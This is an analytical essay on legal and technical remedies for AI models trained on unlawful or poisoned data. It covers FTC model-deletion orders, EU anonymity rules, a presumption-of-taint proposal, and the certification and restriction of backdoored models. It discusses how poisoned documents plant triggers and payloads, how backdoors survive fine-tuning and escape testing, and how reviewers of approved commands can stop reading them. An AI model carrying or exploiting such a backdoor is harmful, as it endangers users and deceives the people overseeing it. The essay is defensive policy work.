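Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used a Facebook app to collect the profiles of more than 50 million people. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, ordered the company to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" derived even partly from it. Margot Kaminski, in a Jotwell review, dates model deletion as a remedy to this order. Deleting the data alone would have achieved little because a model still works after its training data is gone (Wilf-Townsend 2025). FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter's reason for the remedy, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024), was that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from an algorithm built with it.

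Later orders used similar wording, as Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, recounts.

| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | Models to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | It told app users that it would not collect identifiable data, and then did | Any that originated even partly from the data |
| Everalbum, 2021 | It implied that its photo app used face recognition only if users turned it on, but most could not turn it off | Any developed even partly with the users' biometric data |
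| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, 2022 | They collected children's data without proper notice to parents or their consent | Any developed even partly with that data |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Its shops used face recognition carelessly, and staff stopped innocent customers | Any derived even partly from the photos and videos it had collected |

Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received the images to delete their models.

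These orders apply the strictest meaning of clean, under which any tainted data in a model's history makes the whole model unclean. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and argues that it makes little sense for a leading language model, which may owe almost none of its value to the unlawful data. He would first ask how much of the model's value comes from that data. If very little does, a court could still order deletion, but it would have to consider how blameworthy the company was, who would be harmed by deletion, and whether fine-tuning, unlearning or filtering would be enough.

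Lee's objection to deletion resembles the doctrine of inevitable discovery. Deletion leaves a company with no model, although it might well have trained nearly the same model without the unlawful data. If it had been illegal to train GPT-4 on Shakespeare, OpenAI would presumably have trained it without Shakespeare. Lee also warns that deletion can have little effect on the wrongdoer and can harm bystanders. Rite Aid had bought its face-recognition system from other companies and did not develop models, so the order to delete models affected it little. If a regulator ordered the deletion of a widely used general model, every business that had built a product on it would suffer.

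The FTC has since become more reluctant to use the remedy. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company. The settlement did not require anyone to delete data. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that on the same day commissioner Mark Meador said people view deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule it out. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed the FTC to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes an order that the FTC has set aside, which had barred the company Rytr from offering an AI service for writing customer reviews.

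Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, although the agency had not accused it of wrongdoing. The company told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the data, but it did not answer Reuters' questions about how many there were or how long they had been in use. Outsiders therefore have little information with which to check that statement.

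### When unlawful training stops mattering

European regulators can also order a company to erase a model, but they do not treat unlawful training as a permanent taint. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out this position in Opinion 28/2024. If a model still contains personal data and the company that trained it unlawfully keeps using it, regulators decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. A second company that deploys such a model should make its own appropriate check on how the developer obtained the data. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous, the unlawful training no longer affects whether anyone's later use of it is lawful.

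A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data from it, directly or through queries, by any means reasonably likely to be used. This test concerns what the model retains, regardless of what data it was trained on. A court in Munich also looked at what remained in the weights when it ruled against Suno, a music generator. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026), the court ordered the company to stop storing six works in the model's parameters and to stop offering that model in Germany.

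A similar rule for backdoors would clear a model once the risk of anyone producing the payload was insignificant. It would be harder to apply, because the auditor may not know the attacker's trigger, whereas an auditor who looks for leaked personal data can try the same attacks as anyone else.

### A presumption of taint

The most detailed proposal for applying the poisonous-tree doctrine to models comes from Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*. They are concerned about a developer who trains one model on copyrighted works, filters its output and trains a second model on what is left, perhaps for several generations. To win a copyright case, an author normally has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. After a few generations there may be nothing similar to point to, even if the latest model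 owes much of its ability to the copied works. Their proposal has five steps:

1. A court rules that the original model's training infringed copyright, and that neither fair use nor any other defence excuses it.
2. The author makes an initial case that a later model is "principally derived" from the original.
3. The court presumes that the later model is tainted, and its developer must respond.
4. The developer can rebut the presumption by proving either a clean lineage or a purged taint.
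5. If it fails, the court chooses a remedy in proportion to the harm.

In 2025 a US court made the kind of ruling the first step requires. It held that ROSS Intelligence had no fair-use defence for training a legal research tool on the headnotes of Westlaw, a competing service.

Model B is principally derived from model A if B started from A's weights, was trained as A's student, or was made by merging A's weights with another model's. B is also principally derived from A if A's output makes up a material part of B's training data. Some large models consist of separate modules, and a court could find only some of those modules tainted.

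Mukherjee and Chang would require the developer to persuade the court on the balance of probabilities, not merely to produce some evidence. They cite a rule in US patent law for cases where a manufacturer's process is hidden. Once the patent owner has made an initial showing, the manufacturer has to prove that it used a different process.

To show that a model's lineage is clean, its developer hands over a "Provenance Packet" containing hashes (fingerprints) of every dataset, the licences, a record of which checkpoint came from which, and the scripts to repeat the build. If the documents don't settle the matter, a neutral expert can test the model without revealing its weights to the other side. If the developer failed to keep its logs once a lawsuit was foreseeable, it could face sanctions, or the court could assume that the missing logs would have counted against it.

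To show that a taint has been removed, the developer must retrain the model on clean data or prove that unlearning worked. Independent auditors would have to commit to their methods in advance. Tests that look for traces of particular training examples could support the developer's claim but not settle it, because their error rates are too high.

A court would start by ordering the tainted modules disabled, or by barring the model for as long as lawful development would have taken. It could also award royalties or profits. It would order the model destroyed only in exceptional cases.

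Mukherjee and Chang compare their two forms of rebuttal to independent source and attenuation, but they offer no equivalent of inevitable discovery. A developer whose model would have turned out the same without the copied works could only argue, at the second step, that the model was not principally derived from them.

The law professor Mark Lemley warned against such doctrines in a 2017 article, *The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law*. As Mukherjee and Chang summarise it, he worried that a strict rule would punish valuable products that don't themselves infringe. He would consider the infringer's state of mind, how easily the IP owner could act against the products that do infringe, and how much the final product contributes of its own. Mukherjee and Chang reply that these factors become unworkable over several generations of models, because automated steps obscure anyone's intent and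 nobody can measure what one input contributed.

Their reply is convincing about detection, which gets harder with each generation, but less convincing about contribution. If nobody can measure how much the copied works added, the amount may be large or negligible, and their rule resolves that doubt against the later developer. Requiring a court ruling first makes this less common, but it doesn't help a developer several generations later who added most of the model's value and has no records from the start of the chain.

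### What changes when the problem is a backdoor

Wilf-Townsend's test of value gives the wrong answer for a backdoor. Poisoned documents add practically nothing to a model's value, so the test would count against deletion even if the payload could destroy a company's files. The remedy should depend on the harm the backdoor could do. Lemley's concern for useful products is still relevant because it favours repairing a model over destroying it, but a model's usefulness does not make its backdoor less dangerous.

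Waiting for a court to rule that a model is tainted would take too long, since the attacker may be anonymous and the backdoor works from the first day. But presuming taint in any model that might have been trained on poisoned data would cover every model trained on the open web. The presumption should require specific evidence, such as poisoned documents in the training text or an observed payload. That evidence should first create a duty to investigate the model rather than withdraw it, or even a failed attack could take a model off the market.

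A rule that depends on finding poison gives developers a reason not to look for it. Mukherjee and Chang's approach to missing logs suggests requiring developers to keep their training text and search it whenever someone reports a credible attack, and counting a missing archive against them.

The definition of "principally derived" needs to change too. It works for inherited weights, since a backdoor can survive extensive further training. But its threshold, a "material part" of the training data, is too high for planted documents, since a few hundred can be enough to create a backdoor.

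Compensation doesn't remove a backdoor from a model's weights either, so the backdoor still threatens users who had no part in the agreement. Copyright claims differ because an owner can accept payment for past copying. The authors who sued the AI company Anthropic, for example, agreed to a proposed settlement of $1.5 billion.

### Who can carry the burden

The best argument for placing the burden on developers is that they hold the evidence, which is also the reasoning behind the patent rule. Developers can keep good records cheaply if they start before training, whereas a customer cannot reconstruct them.

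That argument applies only to what a developer controls. Suppose a five-person company downloads a model, fine-tunes it on its own customer-service records and sells the result. The company can account for those records and test the finished model, but it can't account for the original publisher's training data. Because backdoors can be undetectable, no amount of testing could rule out one planted through that data. Requiring the company to prove that the model's whole lineage is clean would effectively ban the product.

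Mukherjee and Chang accept that large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. But they expect small firms to benefit from cures limited to single components and from standard, certified training sets. They also argue that today's legal uncertainty may deter small firms even more than a demanding rule would. Cheap component-level cures are doubtful for backdoors, because most models have no component that holds only the backdoor. Certified training sets would help more, though only a developer who trains from scratch can rely on them fully.

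It would be fairer to divide the burden of proof according to who has the evidence. The original publisher would account for the pretraining data, the code and the starting weights. Anyone who modified the model would account for their own changes and then repeat the tests. Businesses that used the same unmodified weights could all rely on one set of records from the publisher.

A publisher who gives weights away earns no money from the release to pay for an audit, and might stop publishing if the law required one. Users would then be unable to inspect the model, and the alternatives would be no safer. A better rule would let the publisher state that it makes no claim about provenance, and leave users to limit what they do with the model. The rule should also give publishers credit for releasing the training text, because anyone can then search it for newly discovered attacks, whereas users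 of a closed model have to trust the developer's own search.

### What current rules certify

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and attacks on pretrained components. The article does not require proof that the measures worked on a particular model. For most high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own compliance.

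The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. As Mukherjee and Chang note, the provider may write this summary in narrative form and list the main data sources. A summary that named a web crawl would be accurate whether or not the crawl contained 500,000 poisoned documents.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives developers a shared vocabulary and describes defences and their limits, but it is voluntary guidance and sets no test for models. A model's signature identifies only its publisher. Data records and "bills of materials", which list the datasets and components behind a model, are only as reliable as the people who fill them in. None of these certifies that a model has no backdoor, because a developer could follow the guidance, sign the model and complete the records, and still release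 a model with one.

### Two kinds of assurance

Achille and colleagues classify methods for removing data by whether each could support a deterministic certificate, meaning the removed data has no effect on the model, or a probabilistic one, meaning the effect is close to zero.

| When the developer acts | Deterministic | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|
| After training | Retraining without the data | Unlearning |
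| Before training, to make later removal easier | Separate sub-models for separate parts of the data | None listed |
| Before training, to make removal unnecessary | Training on synthetic data that imitates the original | Differential privacy |

The strength of a probabilistic certificate depends on its numbers. Suppose an investigator knows the whole dataset and wants to tell whether the developer trained on one particular document. The investigator picks a test that wrongly answers "yes" for a share α of models trained without it. If training was differentially private, the test's chance of correctly answering "yes" is at most

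e^ε · α + δ.

With α = 5% and δ close to zero, an ε of 0.1 limits that chance to 5.5%, which is barely better than guessing. An ε of 1 limits it to 13.6%. With an ε of 3, the limit exceeds 100%, so the certificate provides no guarantee for this test. A certificate that cites differential privacy is useless to a reader unless it states both ε and how many documents the guarantee covers.

A deterministic certificate covers only the data listed in it, though it sounds stronger. The entry for synthetic data is also unsafe where poison is concerned, because a backdoor can pass invisibly through a model's output.

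The two kinds also require different auditors. Achille and colleagues distinguish structural methods, which build the guarantee into how the developer trains the model, from empirical methods, which require someone to measure the result. An auditor needs the training records to check a structural method and the finished model to check an empirical one.

### What a certificate should state

No standard form exists for certifying a model after a poisoning attack. A useful certificate would do more than declare the model free of backdoors. It would state what kind of claim it makes, the evidence for that claim, who checked the evidence, what kind of attacker it assumes, which uses it covers and what would void it.

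The number of tests should follow from the intended use. If N different triggered prompts, drawn from the same range as real use, all produce harmless answers, then with 95% confidence the payload appears on at most about 3/N of such prompts. Over n encounters with the trigger, the chance of at least one payload is therefore at most about 3n/N. To keep this below a chosen risk r, the auditor needs

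N ≥ 3n / r.

To certify a total risk of at most 1% over 1,000 encounters, a tester would need to run 300,000 prompts without seeing a payload. A test of 3,000 prompts would support the same claim for only ten encounters.

Suppose the developer in the running case retrains from new random weights on the filtered text, then uses trusted examples to train the model to ignore the known trigger. If every check went well, the certificate might read as follows.

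| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claims | Independent source: the model learned nothing from the 495,000 identified documents. Attenuation: the known trigger has at most a 1% chance of producing the payload in 1,000 encounters. No claim about other triggers in the estimated 5,000 missed documents. |
| Evidence | Fingerprints of all training files. Records showing that the old model did not write, grade or select any training data. No payload on 300,000 prompts with the known trigger (95% confidence). |
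| Checked by | An outside auditor, who compared the files with their fingerprints and ran the prompts. The auditor relied on the developer's word for the random starting weights. |
| Assumed attacker | Someone who could publish web pages but could not alter the code, the random numbers, the network's structure or the post-training data. The developer is assumed to be honest. |
| Uses covered | Help with programming, where a person reads and approves every command before it runs. |
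| Void if | Anyone changes the weights, lets the model run commands unattended, finds more poisoned documents in the training text, or observes the payload. |

The certificate limits the model's uses because of the claim missing from the first row. Nobody knows whether the 5,000 documents planted a second trigger, so the certificate relies on a person to reject harmful commands. This safeguard is imperfect because people who approve hundreds of commands a day may stop reading them.

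A customer can accept the assumption that the developer is honest if they worry only about strangers on the web, but not if they suspect the supplier.

A certificate for the repaired model could not state that the model came from an independent source, but it could make the same claim about the known trigger as a certificate for a model that did, based on the same number of tests.

### Restricting a model instead of clearing it

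A developer who cannot support a certificate may still be able to offer the model for limited use. Product recalls are similarly flexible, ranging from warning labels and minor repairs to an end to sales, with refunds. Kaminski's review highlights Lee's argument that some calls to delete models are more like a recall than like taking away wrongful profits, because they respond to a danger whether or not anyone did wrong.

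Restrictions can work against a trigger that nobody has identified. For example, Hu and colleagues' download command fails on a machine that cannot reach the attacker's server. An operator could let the agent connect only to approved addresses, but the attacker might then put the script on a popular site that many operators approve.

A restriction is a poor reason to leave a known backdoor unrepaired, because the protection it gives also depends on how often the backdoor fires. Suppose an agent encounters the trigger 1,000 times, produces the payload 5% of the time, and works behind a control that stops 99% of harmful commands. On average, 0.5 harmful commands would get through, with about a 39% chance of at least one. Repairing the model so that it produces the payload only 0.1% of the time would cut that chance to about 1%.

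Some payloads are hard to contain. If a backdoor makes a model write subtly insecure code, blocking the model's network access does not prevent the harm, which occurs later when somebody runs the code. The operator would have to review all the code as if it came from an untrusted source, which might cost more than the model saves.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can enforce restrictions on every customer, but a publisher of open weights can only recommend them. Whoever deploys an open-weight model therefore has to put the restrictions in place and show that they work. Even a small company can do this, because it can test the controls on its own machines by issuing the forbidden commands itself, without knowing how the model was trained.
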